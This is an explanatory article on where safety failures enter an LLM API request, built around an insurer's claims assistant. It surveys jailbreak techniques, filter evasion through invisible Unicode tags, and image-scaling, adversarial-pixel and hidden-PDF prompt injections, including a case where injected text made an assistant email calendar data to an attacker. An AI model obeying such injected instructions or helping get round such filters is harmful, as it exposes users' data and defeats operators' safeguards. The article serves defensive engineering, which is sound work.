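# Where safety failures enter an AI API request: user input, assembled context, model output and leaking responses

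## What happens between an API request and its response?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. It writes answers, summaries and code by adding one likely piece of text after another. Many companies that build products on an LLM rent access to it instead of running it themselves, from a provider such as OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their applications reach the model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for one program to request work from another. A request is one call to that API, including everything the application sends in it. The application can then show the response, store it or act on it.

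A conventional web service usually gives the same output for the same input, and it treats whatever a customer types in the name field as a name. An LLM API looks similar from the outside, but the model may give different outputs for the same input and may treat text in the name field as an instruction. Safety failures can therefore enter a request at several places, either through an attack on the application or during ordinary use. The easiest way to find these places is to follow a single request from start to finish.

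### One request, step by step

For example, an insurer might have a claims assistant on its website. A customer uploads a photo of a plumber's receipt for mending a burst pipe and asks whether her policy covers the repair. The assistant looks up the relevant passages of the policy, adds the customer's record, and shows a formatted answer on a web page.

Four parties are involved. The developer, here the insurer's own software team, builds the application. The provider runs the model. The user types into the application. A third party is anyone else whose words reach the model, here the plumber who printed the receipt and may never have heard of the assistant.

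The customer's question arrives as plain text and needs little preparation. The photo arrives as a compressed file, which software has to decode into pixels and, if the picture is large, shrink. Anthropic divides each image into patches of 28 by 28 pixels and counts each patch as one visual token. Tokens are the units, often pieces of words, in which a model reads and writes. In Anthropic's example, an A4 page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels would use 39 × 55 = 2,145 visual tokens. That is over the limit, so the page is shrunk to 924 by 1,307 pixels and loses about a quarter of its pixels. The loss hardly matters on a page of large type, but it may make a 3 on a faint till receipt hard to recognise. Because of the resizing, a check on the original file inspects a different picture from the one the model receives. OpenAI also resizes images, and rejects any that still exceed 30,000 patches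 afterwards.

Documents change even more. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the API sends the model both the text and the page images of a PDF, but only the text of a Word file or slide deck, without any embedded pictures or charts. It takes up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet in a spreadsheet and adds a model-written summary. If the plumber had sent a Word invoice with the total inside a picture, the model would not have received the total, and its answer might not have shown that anything was missing. The application can also send a web address instead of the file, which lets whoever controls that address decide what the model receives.

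Next, the application searches a document store and gives the model the best matches. This step is called retrieval, or in full, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search typically ranks passages by how closely their meaning resembles the question, so a high-ranking passage may still be false or come from an outdated policy. The application doesn't need this ranking to find the customer's record, because it can look that up in an ordinary database by account number.

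The application now arranges all this into messages, each labeled with a role such as "system" or "user". The request body below simplifies the format in Anthropic's *Vision*, with descriptions in place of the real content.

```
{
  "model": "[name of the model]",
  "max_tokens": 1024,
  "system": "[standing instructions for the assistant]",
  "messages": [
    { "role": "user",
      "content": [
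        { "type": "image", "source": "[photo of the receipt]" },
        { "type": "text", "text": "[policy passages from the search]" },
        { "type": "text", "text": "[the customer's record]" },
        { "type": "text", "text": "[the customer's question]" }
      ] }
  ]
}
```

| Part | Who wrote it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Developer | Developer, provider |
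| Photo of the receipt | Plumber (the print), user (the picture) | User, developer, provider |
| Policy passages | The insurer's staff | Developer, provider; the user has her own policy but does not see which passages the search chose |
| Customer's record | The insurer's staff, the user, and third parties whose letters are on file | Developer, provider |
| Question | User | User, developer, provider |

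The model's context is everything it reads for one answer. Here that means the five parts in the table. In other applications it also includes earlier messages and the descriptions and results of tools, which are programs the model can call. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the policy passages and the record form the hidden context, which the application does not show to the user. The provider's machines process the whole context, so each request sends a customer's personal data outside the insurer's systems.

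Both providers rank message roles. OpenAI has four roles (developer, system, user and assistant), and its *Get a model response* gives instructions in developer and system messages precedence over those in user messages. Anthropic has user and assistant messages and a system field that comes before them, and it now also accepts system messages in the middle of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, Claude treats system text as coming from the application's operator and user text as coming from the end user, and it follows the operator when the two conflict. Anthropic therefore warns developers to keep retrieved documents and web content out of system messages, which would give that text the operator's authority. It tells them to use tool result blocks instead, which are sent in messages with the role "user".

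So a role records where the application put a text but not who wrote it. In the example, the single user message contains text written by the customer, the insurer's staff, the plumber and anyone whose letter is on file.

Earlier turns of a conversation raise the same problem. The model retains nothing between requests, so either the application resends the whole conversation each time or the provider stores it and puts it before the new input. OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes the second option. OpenAI presumes that the model wrote any text under the assistant role, but when the application resends the conversation, the application supplies that text. A bad sentence in the first turn is also included in the input for later requests.

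A model takes a single sequence of tokens as input, so the list of messages in a request has to be converted first. A chat template, which is a fixed rule, writes the messages out one after another, with special markers to show where each begins and ends and which role it has. A tokenizer then splits the resulting text into tokens and replaces each with a number. With a rented model, the provider performs both steps.

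*LLM Security Basics*, from the engineering newsletter ByteByteGo, compares a model's input with a parameterized database query, which keeps the command separate from the user's input. A name typed into such a query stays a name even if it spells out a database command. The newsletter goes too far when it claims that a model's input has no marker between commands and information, since role markers serve roughly that purpose. The comparison still holds, because role markers are themselves tokens and no separate mechanism enforces them. Their effect comes from training. The Amazon Web Services guide *Anthropic Claude Messages API* notes that Anthropic trains Claude on alternating user and assistant turns.

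The model uses the token sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same request can produce different answers. Many applications stream the answer, showing each piece as it arrives.

When the model stops generating, the application has to find out why. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven possible reasons. AWS's *MessageStopEvent* lists nine, including two for malformed output, for Amazon's Bedrock service, which offers models from several makers. OpenAI spreads the same information over several fields.

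| What happened | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer came to its natural end | `end_turn` | status `completed` | `end_turn` |
| The answer reached its length limit | `max_tokens` | incomplete, `max_output_tokens` | `max_tokens` |
| The model or a filter declined | `refusal` | a refusal in place of text, incomplete with `content_filter`, or an error code | `guardrail_intervened`, `content_filtered` |

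A developer who watches only for errors will miss much of this. Anthropic returns a refusal as an ordinary successful response, and an answer cut off in mid-sentence arrives the same way. In a stream the stop reason comes only in a late event, after the text it concerns. Suppose the answer should run "your policy covers the repair unless the pipe had been leaking for some time" and the limit falls after "repair". The customer has read a promise before the application could know that half of the sentence was missing. The parsing code also has to cope with values it has never met, because Anthropic reserves the right to add new ones without changing the version of the API. (The current version dates from 21 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.)

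Finally, the application parses the answer, turns it into a web page and, in most designs, logs the request and the response. The log then holds a second copy of the receipt and the customer's record, which engineers without access to the claims database may be able to read.

### Where trust changes

Security engineers look in such a chain for trust boundaries, the points where data passes from a party or component the developer trusts less to one the developer trusts more. Data that crosses a trust boundary needs checking before anything relies on it.

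One boundary in the claims assistant is between the customer's browser and the application, since the insurer has no control over what people type or upload. Another is between the documents and the context, because the insurer wrote the policy but the customer's record may contain letters from plumbers, garages and neighbours. The receipt crosses both boundaries, and the plumber may be dishonest even if the customer is honest.

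The boundary between the model and the application is easier to overlook, because the insurer chose the model and pays for it, and so may see no reason to distrust its output. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, an analysis for the security firm NCC Group, nccdavid (2024) argues that developers should treat a language model as a potential attacker, validate its output, and deny it access to anything they would deny to an attacker. nccdavid describes a hypothetical data server that both the model and the public part of the application can reach. If the model can read records that the public part would not release, a user can get them by asking the model.

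The advice applies even if the "attacker" is a program with no hostile aim, because its output depends on the whole context, and a stranger may have written part of it. It is safest to trust the answer no more than the least trustworthy text in that context. Models have improved since 2024, and Anthropic now trains Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to resist instructions that arrive inside tool results. However, this training may also make them ignore a genuine system message if the application places it directly after a tool result. Because the models can still follow injected instructions or ignore genuine ones, developers cannot treat this resistance as a security boundary.

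Data also crosses these boundaries outward. When the answer returns to the browser, it passes from the side the developer trusts more to the side the developer trusts less, and it may carry confidential data with it. Together with the three inward crossings, this makes four points where a safety failure can enter a request: the user's input, the assembled context, the model's output, and the disclosure of secrets or personal data.

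### Attack and accident at the four points

The typical attack through user input is a jailbreak, in which the user tries to make the model break its own safety rules. In a typical accident, a customer uploads the wrong receipt or pastes in an email thread that contains her neighbour's medical details.

An attacker who works through the context is usually a third party. A dishonest plumber could print a line on the receipt that is meant for the model, not the customer. This would be an indirect prompt injection, in which a third party places instructions in content the model reads on someone else's behalf. The context can also go wrong by accident. The search may return last year's policy, or the lookup may fetch the record of another customer with the same surname. Some weaknesses allow both attacks and accidents. nccdavid describes applications that join fields such as username and account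 balance with line breaks, so anyone who can put a line break into one field can make up the contents of the next. A customer who pastes her address on three lines could trigger the same fault without meaning to.

The model's output is dangerous mainly because of how it is used afterwards. An attacker may try to get the model to write code that the customer's browser will run when the page loads. Even without an attack, the model may state a coverage limit that appears nowhere in the policy. A fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the sources is called a hallucination, and it can occur even when every part of the request was in order.

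People can cause disclosure deliberately, as when a user coaxes the assistant into repeating its hidden context or an attacker arranges exfiltration, which means moving data to a place where the attacker can read it. The model can also disclose information as a side effect of being helpful. For example, a customer asks why her payment is late, and the model tells her that the insurer suspects her of an earlier false claim because the record in its context says so.

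Accidental failures and attacks require different evidence. A sample of ordinary traffic gives a fair estimate of how often accidents happen, but it is little help in assessing attacks, because an attacker looks for a rare input that causes a failure and then keeps using it. A filter for hostile phrases will not catch accidents such as an out-of-date policy.

### Why small failure rates add up

Attacks and accidents have one piece of arithmetic in common. Let *p* be the probability that a single try leads to a failure. The try passes safely with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tries all pass safely with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of at least one failure is whatever remains:

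1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 1,000, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. It is under 10% after 100 tries and about 95% after 3,000. For accidents, *n* is the number of ordinary requests, and a busy insurer may handle 1,000 in a morning. For attacks, *n* is the number of attempts. A script can make thousands, and the attacker may need only one to succeed. An attack success rate, the share of attacks or test scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal, therefore means little without the number of attempts each attack was allowed.

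The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that *p* is the same for each, but real attempts often break both conditions. Suppose one wording in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. A wording picked at random then succeeds with *p* = 0.1%, and 1,000 independent picks give the 63% above. But someone who picks one wording at random and sends it 1,000 times still has only a 0.1% chance of success, because every repeat has the same outcome as the first. If an attacker instead learns from each refusal and rewrites the next attempt, *p* rises, and a calculation based on the first attempt's success rate underestimates the chance of success.

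## What can go wrong in the text a user sends?

Users of the claims assistant can send four kinds of bad text. A customer may make a harmful request, such as asking how to pass off an old leak as a sudden burst. She may paste in sensitive data by mistake, such as an email containing her account password. Text she copies from a web page may contain invisible characters, which a filter and the model can process differently. A user may also send input that is expensive to process, such as a whole novel to translate.

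Harmful requests are the hardest to check for because the harm lies in what the message means. Software can count tokens or recognise a card number without interpreting the message.

### Jailbreaks

Providers train their models to refuse many harmful requests. Jailbreaks get around this training by changing the form or setting of a request. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent test of safety filters, sorts 13 jailbreak techniques into three groups. The first group disguises the text, for example by encoding it, translating it into a rare language or drawing its letters with punctuation marks. The second puts the request into a fictional scene or claims some authority for it. The customer with the old leak, for example, might say she is writing a crime novel about insurance fraud. The third buries the request among harmless questions and answers.

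Such tricks probably work because safety training covers fewer forms of language than the model can interpret. Developers therefore add an input check that runs outside the model, examines the message and can block it.

### How an input check works

The simplest check looks for fixed patterns, such as a banned phrase or 16 digits in a row. It is fast, costs almost nothing to run, and leaves no doubt about why it flagged a message. But it ignores meaning, so a rule against "fake a claim" misses "make the leak look recent" and flags a customer who writes "I would never fake a claim".

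A classifier is a model, usually small, trained on labeled examples. It gives a message a score, often one per category of harm, and the application flags the message if a score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages. A classifier can recognize a paraphrase, but it works poorly on harms outside its categories. OpenAI offers a free moderation endpoint, an API address that returns scores in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and violence. Its violence category covers any text that depicts physical injury, so it can flag a harmless injury claim.

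The developer can also ask a general-purpose model to judge whether the message is harmful. This needs no training, and the developer can write the insurer's own rules on fraud into the prompt. A judge is usually slower than a small classifier, and its accuracy depends on the wording of the prompt. Waibl and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified 93.9% of messages correctly with a one-line question but 89.8% when the prompt also listed categories of harm. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the longer prompt raised accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5%. The judge's input also includes the attacker's message, so a jailbreak may mislead it too.

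The table shows some of Waibl and colleagues' results on 1,100 clearly harmful and 300 clearly harmless prompts. The judges answered the one-line question.

| Check | Type | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict setting) | Open classifier | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open model as judge | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
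| GPT-5.2 | Rented model as judge | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Provider's endpoint | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Open classifier | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Open classifier | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 |

OpenAI's endpoint and Llama Guard 4, an openly available classifier from Meta, each missed over a quarter of undisguised harmful prompts. Results also varied widely by topic. OpenAI's endpoint flagged 95% of the prompts about physical harm but only 38% of those about manipulation, which includes scams and fraud, so an insurer worried about fraud would need another check.

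Results from one test may not carry over to another. Google's ShieldGemma caught fewer than a fifth of the harmful prompts here, but *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that it blocked over 98% of harmful medical questions and wrongly blocked 1.3% of harmless ones. Differences in the questions, the settings or both may explain the gap. In the same medical test, the small Llama Guard 3 1B wrongly blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions.

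Disguised requests are harder to judge. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, flagged 95.3% of the jailbreaks that Waibl and colleagues tried, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests disguised in the same ways. It seems to react more to the disguise than to the request inside it. GPT-5.2, used as a judge, flagged 90.5% of the jailbreaks and 15.9% of the disguised harmless requests. Few honest customers disguise their requests, so the 81.9% overstates the rate of false alarms on an ordinary website, although Lakera Guard also flagged 20.3% of the plain harmless prompts. Most of the checks failed on letters drawn with punctuation marks, with a median detection rate of 11.6%.

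### When the harm lies in earlier messages

Suppose the customer asks which water damage her policy covers, and the assistant answers that it covers a sudden burst but not a slow leak. She asks how an assessor can tell the difference, which is a reasonable question. Then she writes, "So how would I make mine look like a burst?" On its own, this message could be harmless. Only the earlier messages show that she is asking for help with fraud, so a check that reads just the newest message could easily miss the problem.

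The remedy is to check the whole conversation at each turn, which takes more computation. If each turn adds 200 tokens, checking only the new text processes 4,000 tokens over 20 turns, while rechecking the whole conversation each time processes 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 42,000. Caching (storing intermediate results from earlier turns) can avoid much of the repeated work.

Waibl and colleagues tested only single messages, so their detection rates don't measure how often attacks spread over several turns are caught. Some of the people Anthropic paid to attack its own filters used this method, approaching the harmful question gradually.

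### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic calls those filters Constitutional Classifiers. They target only help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals.

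A model that was not trained to refuse generates example questions and answers for each topic on a list. Anthropic's team then creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, and trains two classifiers on the results. The input classifier examines the whole prompt. The output classifier updates its score after every token of the answer and stops the stream if the score exceeds a threshold. The team can cover a new threat by editing the list and generating new examples.

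Sharma and colleagues first had people attack a prototype. An estimated 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten weapons questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of them submitted a jailbreak that answered all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. On a sample of their prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the safety-trained model alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product.

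The team then built a version with far fewer refusals and tested it on automatically generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the success rate per attempt as 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The 86% is high partly because the team kept only attempts that worked on a model without safety training. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. They also raised refusals on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic describes as not statistically significant. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the earlier version, not this one with the low refusal rate. In a later bounty programme, someone did find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field.

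*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in its predecessor. An attacker could split a request into harmless-looking fragments and have the model reassemble it, or have the model answer in code words that make sense only alongside the question. The older output classifier never received the question. The new classifier examines the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

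This takes more computing, so the new system works in two stages. A probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the model computes internally as it writes, scores all traffic with very little extra computing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. During a month of running in the background on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computing required.

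Anthropic calls the 0.05% refusal rate an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%, but the two figures come from different traffic and different models. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused 0.073% of live traffic. The drop from 0.073% to 0.05% is about a third.

The evidence on attacks also doesn't clearly show that the new system is harder to break, though it takes much less compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. This count can't be compared with the 4.4%, which is an attack success rate. People found one such attack in about 198,000 attempts on the new system and 13 in 695,000 on the rebuilt older one. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7. If each find is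 independent, there would still be a 12% chance of finding one or none.

Neither generation would help the insurer with fraud, which is outside the constitution.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are attacks, and the detector flags 95% of attacks (its recall) and 1% of harmless requests (its false positive rate). It would flag 950 attacks and 9,990 harmless requests, so about 91% of its alarms would be false.

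- Attacks flagged: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- Harmless requests flagged: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990
- Share of flags that are right: 950 / (950 + 9,990) = 8.7%

Better recall would hardly change this. Even if a detector caught all 1,000 attacks, only 9.1% of its flags would be correct. The false positive rate matters far more, as the table shows with recall held at 95%.

| False positive rate | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
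|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% |

A small test cannot distinguish between these rows. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, but the 95% confidence interval that Waibl and colleagues give for its false positive rate extends to 1.3%. The insurer would have to run the detector on tens of thousands of its own ordinary requests to find out which row applies.

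With the 1% detector, blocking every flagged message would turn away more than ten harmless requests for each attack it stopped. Some would come from people trying to report an injury. Having staff review every flag would avoid this, but at one minute per flag it would take about 180 hours per million requests. Automatic blocking is reasonable if the harm is serious enough to justify many wrong refusals, as with weapons, or if the false positive rate is very low. OpenAI tells developers to treat its moderation scores as signals, not as automatic blocking decisions.

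A flag can also trigger a milder response, such as a transfer to a human claims handler or a second check. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 903 attacks and 100 harmless requests would remain flagged after both checks. But an ambiguous message is likely to mislead both detectors. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which may be why combining the probe with a classifier worked so well.

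Counting flags per account also helps. If errors are independent, a harmless customer who sends ten messages has about a 0.01% chance of three or more flags. Errors aren't independent when a customer's subject, such as an assault, keeps setting off the filter.

### Invisible characters

A filter can protect the model only if both receive the same text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some invisible characters. One group, the Tags block, duplicates English letters, digits and punctuation, and almost no font displays it. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) notes that security researchers have documented since 2024 how several leading models read these characters as ordinary text and follow instructions in them. A customer who copies a paragraph from a web page could unknowingly paste such text into the claims assistant.

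The filter and the model might process different versions of a message. For example, the filter may remove invisible characters before it scores the text, while the application sends the original to the model. Differences between tokenizers can have a similar effect. An odd spelling may split a word into pieces that the filter doesn't recognise, although the model still interprets the word correctly.

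Invisible instructions in a user's text are more dangerous when the model has tools. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) found that models almost never obeyed these instructions if they had neither tools nor a hint about how to decode them. With tools, a model can run code to decode the hidden text and then follow it.

The developer should clean the text once and send the same cleaned version to both the filter and the model. Removing the Tags block is a sensible start, but some Indic scripts and emoji need zero-width characters, so the developer shouldn't remove all of those. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the cleaned text and raising an alert if cleaning removed hidden characters. It also advises testing whether the filter's tokenizer treats such characters the same way the model's does.

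### Sensitive data that users paste in by mistake

OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, ranks sensitive information disclosure second in its 2026 list of risks for LLM applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), disclosure typically starts when users accidentally enter such data. Since every request goes to the provider, the best time to remove the data is before sending the request.

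Redaction replaces sensitive details with placeholders. "Anna Weiss says Tom Hale's pipe burst on 3 March" becomes "[PERSON_1] says [PERSON_2]'s pipe burst on [DATE_1]". The application keeps the real values on its own servers and puts them back into the answer.

Card numbers are fairly easy to find, because their last digit is a checksum that nine out of ten random numbers fail. Names are harder to find, because a word like "Rose" may be a person or a flower, and a classifier that looks for names will miss some. Even removing every name may not hide who someone is if the message mentions "the baker opposite the station".

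Redaction can also remove facts that the answer depends on. If the policy began on 1 March, the model needs the date of the burst to work out whether the customer had cover. Shifting all dates by the same number of days preserves their order but may hide that the pipe burst during a frost. If every name becomes "[PERSON]", the model can't tell the customer from her neighbour. The developer can measure this loss by running a set of past questions with and without redaction and comparing the answers. A sensible rule for the claims assistant would be to always remove passwords and card numbers, since no question about cover depends on them, and to keep the dates.

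To catch accidents, the check can run in the customer's browser and warn her before anything reaches the insurer. A browser check would not stop an attacker, who can send requests without using the web page.

### Input that runs up cost

OWASP calls uncontrolled use of a model "unbounded consumption" and ranks it sixth in its 2026 list of risks, up from tenth. An attacker can use it to inflate the developer's bill, slow the service for everyone else or collect enough answers to train a copy of the model. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises limiting the number of requests from one source. Such quotas are needed but aren't enough on their own, because requests vary widely in size.

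Suppose the provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A normal claims question with 2,000 tokens of context and a 300-token answer costs about 1 cent. A novel of 200,000 tokens with an 8,000-token answer costs 72 cents. Under a limit of 100 requests a day, a customer could spend about $1 on normal questions or $72 on novels. The novel also stays in the conversation, so even a follow-up of "thanks" makes the model process all 200,000 tokens again, although caching may lower the price.

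The application should therefore count the tokens before it sends a request, reject input that is too long and cap the length of the answer. It also needs a spending limit because prices differ between models and one question may trigger several model calls or paid tools. The safest method is to reserve the highest possible cost before each call and release the unused part afterwards. If the application adds up costs only when answers arrive, a script can send 500 requests at once before the total changes.

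These limits should apply both to each user and to the service as a whole. With only an overall limit, one attacker could use up the daily budget by early morning and lock out every customer. Per-user limits make this harder, but an attacker could get around them by opening more accounts. The length check should also run before any classifier or judge, so that the insurer doesn't pay for a safety check on the entire novel.

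## What new risks come with images, audio and files?

A filter that reads only a request's text fields misses the words in a photo of a receipt, because they arrive as pixels. Audio and documents cause similar problems because of how software prepares each for the model.

### How a file becomes model input

Software decodes the photo, shrinks it and divides it into patches. A neural network called a vision encoder then turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows. The model also represents each text token as a vector, so it can process patches and words in one sequence. Nothing in this process separates writing from the rest of the picture, so the printed total and the customer's thumb become vectors of the same kind.

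Older voice systems transcribed speech and gave the language model only the transcript. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how newer models process the sound itself. Some convert it into tokens from a fixed list, others into vectors, and a few combine the two. These models can respond to music or background noise, which a transcript would leave out, but the developer no longer has a transcript to check.

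A PDF contains instructions for drawing the page and separate information about which letters the drawn shapes represent. A viewer uses the drawing instructions, while text extraction software uses the letter information. The model may receive the extracted text, images of the pages or both.

So the person, the check and the model may each receive a different version of the same file. The customer sees a 12-megapixel photo on her phone, a moderation service might score a thumbnail of it, and the model receives a copy about a third as wide as the original if the limit in Anthropic's example applies. Several of the attacks below, though not the simplest, depend on such a difference.

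### Words in a picture

An attacker doesn't need access to the model to put an instruction in an image. A dishonest plumber, for example, could print one on his receipt. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which misleading text still misled models after it was printed and the printout was photographed.

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) measured a related attack in which the user sends a jailbreak as an image of black text on a white background. The study tried 1,000 harmful prompts on four models. Three of them were accessed through a provider, with its guardrails switched off. The table shows how often each model complied.

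| Model | Typed prompt | Picture, most effective letter size | Picture, 6-pixel letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% | 23.9% |

Attacks on GPT-4o and Claude succeeded much less often when the prompt was in a picture than when it was typed. But applications usually also have a text filter, which can make picture attacks the more successful kind. If the filter stopped 90% of the typed attacks that would otherwise succeed against Claude but never received the words in pictures, typed attacks would succeed about 4.7% of the time and picture attacks up to 21.6%.

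The attack's success rate rose steeply as text height increased from 6 to 10 pixels, then levelled off. A line of text 30 pixels tall in a phone photo is still about 10 pixels tall after the photo shrinks to a third of its width, so ordinary resizing may leave it readable. Heavy blur cut the success rate from 18.0% to 0.7% on Claude and from 74.5% to 26.7% on Mistral, but the insurer can't rely on blurring because it would also make the total on the receipt hard to read.

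These tests measured jailbreaks, not instructions from a third party, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of attacks that combine text and images, covers newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It concludes that safety training still works relatively poorly on text inside images.

### Changes too small to notice

An image can also influence a model without any text that a person would notice. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes these values by at most 16 to make an encoder produce vectors close to those for a sentence the attacker chooses. Part of the change is a very faint copy of that sentence.

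This method needs a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, to work out which pixels to change. Providers keep the weights of their commercial models secret, so Ding and colleagues prepared the images on three openly available encoders and sent them to commercial models through the API. The images often worked there too, presumably because encoders trained on similar pictures produce similar vectors.

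In a test that asked models only to describe each of 1,000 images, the attack succeeded on 54.4% with GPT-5 and 73.2% with Gemini 2.5. It succeeded much less often with Claude 4.5, on 7 of 100 images in a smaller test. However, an attack counted as successful if a judge model rated the answer's similarity to the attacker's sentence above 0.3. The average rating across all GPT-5 answers was 0.246. Even if every failure had scored zero, the successes would average only about 0.45, so many were probably partial.

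In a second, clearer test, Ding and colleagues tried to make the models answer "None of the above" to 100 science questions about pictures. The attack worked on 58% of the questions with GPT-5 and 2% with Claude 4.5, and the similarity scores suggest nearly all of these answers matched the target. An insurer that asks a model "Does this photo show water damage?" should therefore worry about this attack even if the model has no tools.

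The plumber would have to send his receipt as a digital file, because printing and photographing it would probably destroy such fine changes. A dishonest customer could alter her own photo before uploading it.

### Words that appear after resizing

Software shrinks a picture by computing each new pixel from several old ones, giving some more weight than others. An attacker who changes mainly the heavily weighted pixels can produce an image that looks harmless at full size but shows words in the smaller copy.

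In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025), the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated this on several products, including Gemini's website and API, Google Assistant and the AI service Genspark. In one demonstration, a user gave an image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The shrunken copy contained instructions that made the assistant email the user's calendar data to the attacker. It didn't ask the user first, because the default settings for a connected service approved every tool call.

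This attack doesn't require access to the model's weights. Trail of Bits sent test patterns to each product to find out how it shrank images, but published no success rate. *Chameleon* (2025) claims a success rate of 87–91% for a version that adjusts the image based on the model's responses, using about 12 to 16 API calls per attack.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) report much lower attack success rates, except under extreme shrinking, in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They made 300 images using feedback from an open model, then tested them unchanged on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash. They counted an attack as successful if the model reported the planted words in the small copy but not in the 512-pixel-wide original.

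| Width of the small copy | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.8% |
| 128 pixels | 17.7% |
| 224 pixels | 6.9% |
| 336 pixels | 5.6% |

The first row shows an eightfold reduction in width, while a phone photo sent to Claude might shrink about threefold. These particular images would therefore probably work poorly against the claims assistant. An attacker who adapts to its resizing method could do better, and thumbnails are riskier.

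The models also rarely acted on the words. In a browser test, Gemini-3-Flash took an action that served the attacker in 4.0% of cases, compared with 2.3% for the baseline. The figures for GPT-4o were 3.7% and 1.7%. With 300 cases, the differences are five and six cases, which could be due to chance.

### Text hidden in a document

The simplest way to hide text in a PDF is to print it in white on a white page. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) reports that every tool that extracted text from the PDF source included the hidden text, while optical character recognition (OCR), which recognises letters in an image of the page, did not. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) lists other ways job applicants can hide text, such as placing it outside the visible page or behind other elements.

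*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) identifies 25 ways to make the extracted text differ from the visible page. Some of them use no hidden text, so a filter for hidden text would find nothing to remove. For example, an invoice could show a total of €180 while the characters stored for that same total are extracted as €1,800.

In March 2026, Liu and Ming tested seven commercial services through their APIs, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3. Between 12 and 21 of the 25 methods worked on each service. They counted a method as working if it succeeded in at least one of ten calls, but 161 of the 169 successful combinations succeeded in eight or more. None of the 1,260 control runs without the manipulation produced the planted text. An attacker only needs to get a file into the application and doesn't need access to the weights or the API.

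The planted texts were false facts, so this experiment doesn't measure how often models obey hidden instructions, but a false total alone can harm an insurer.

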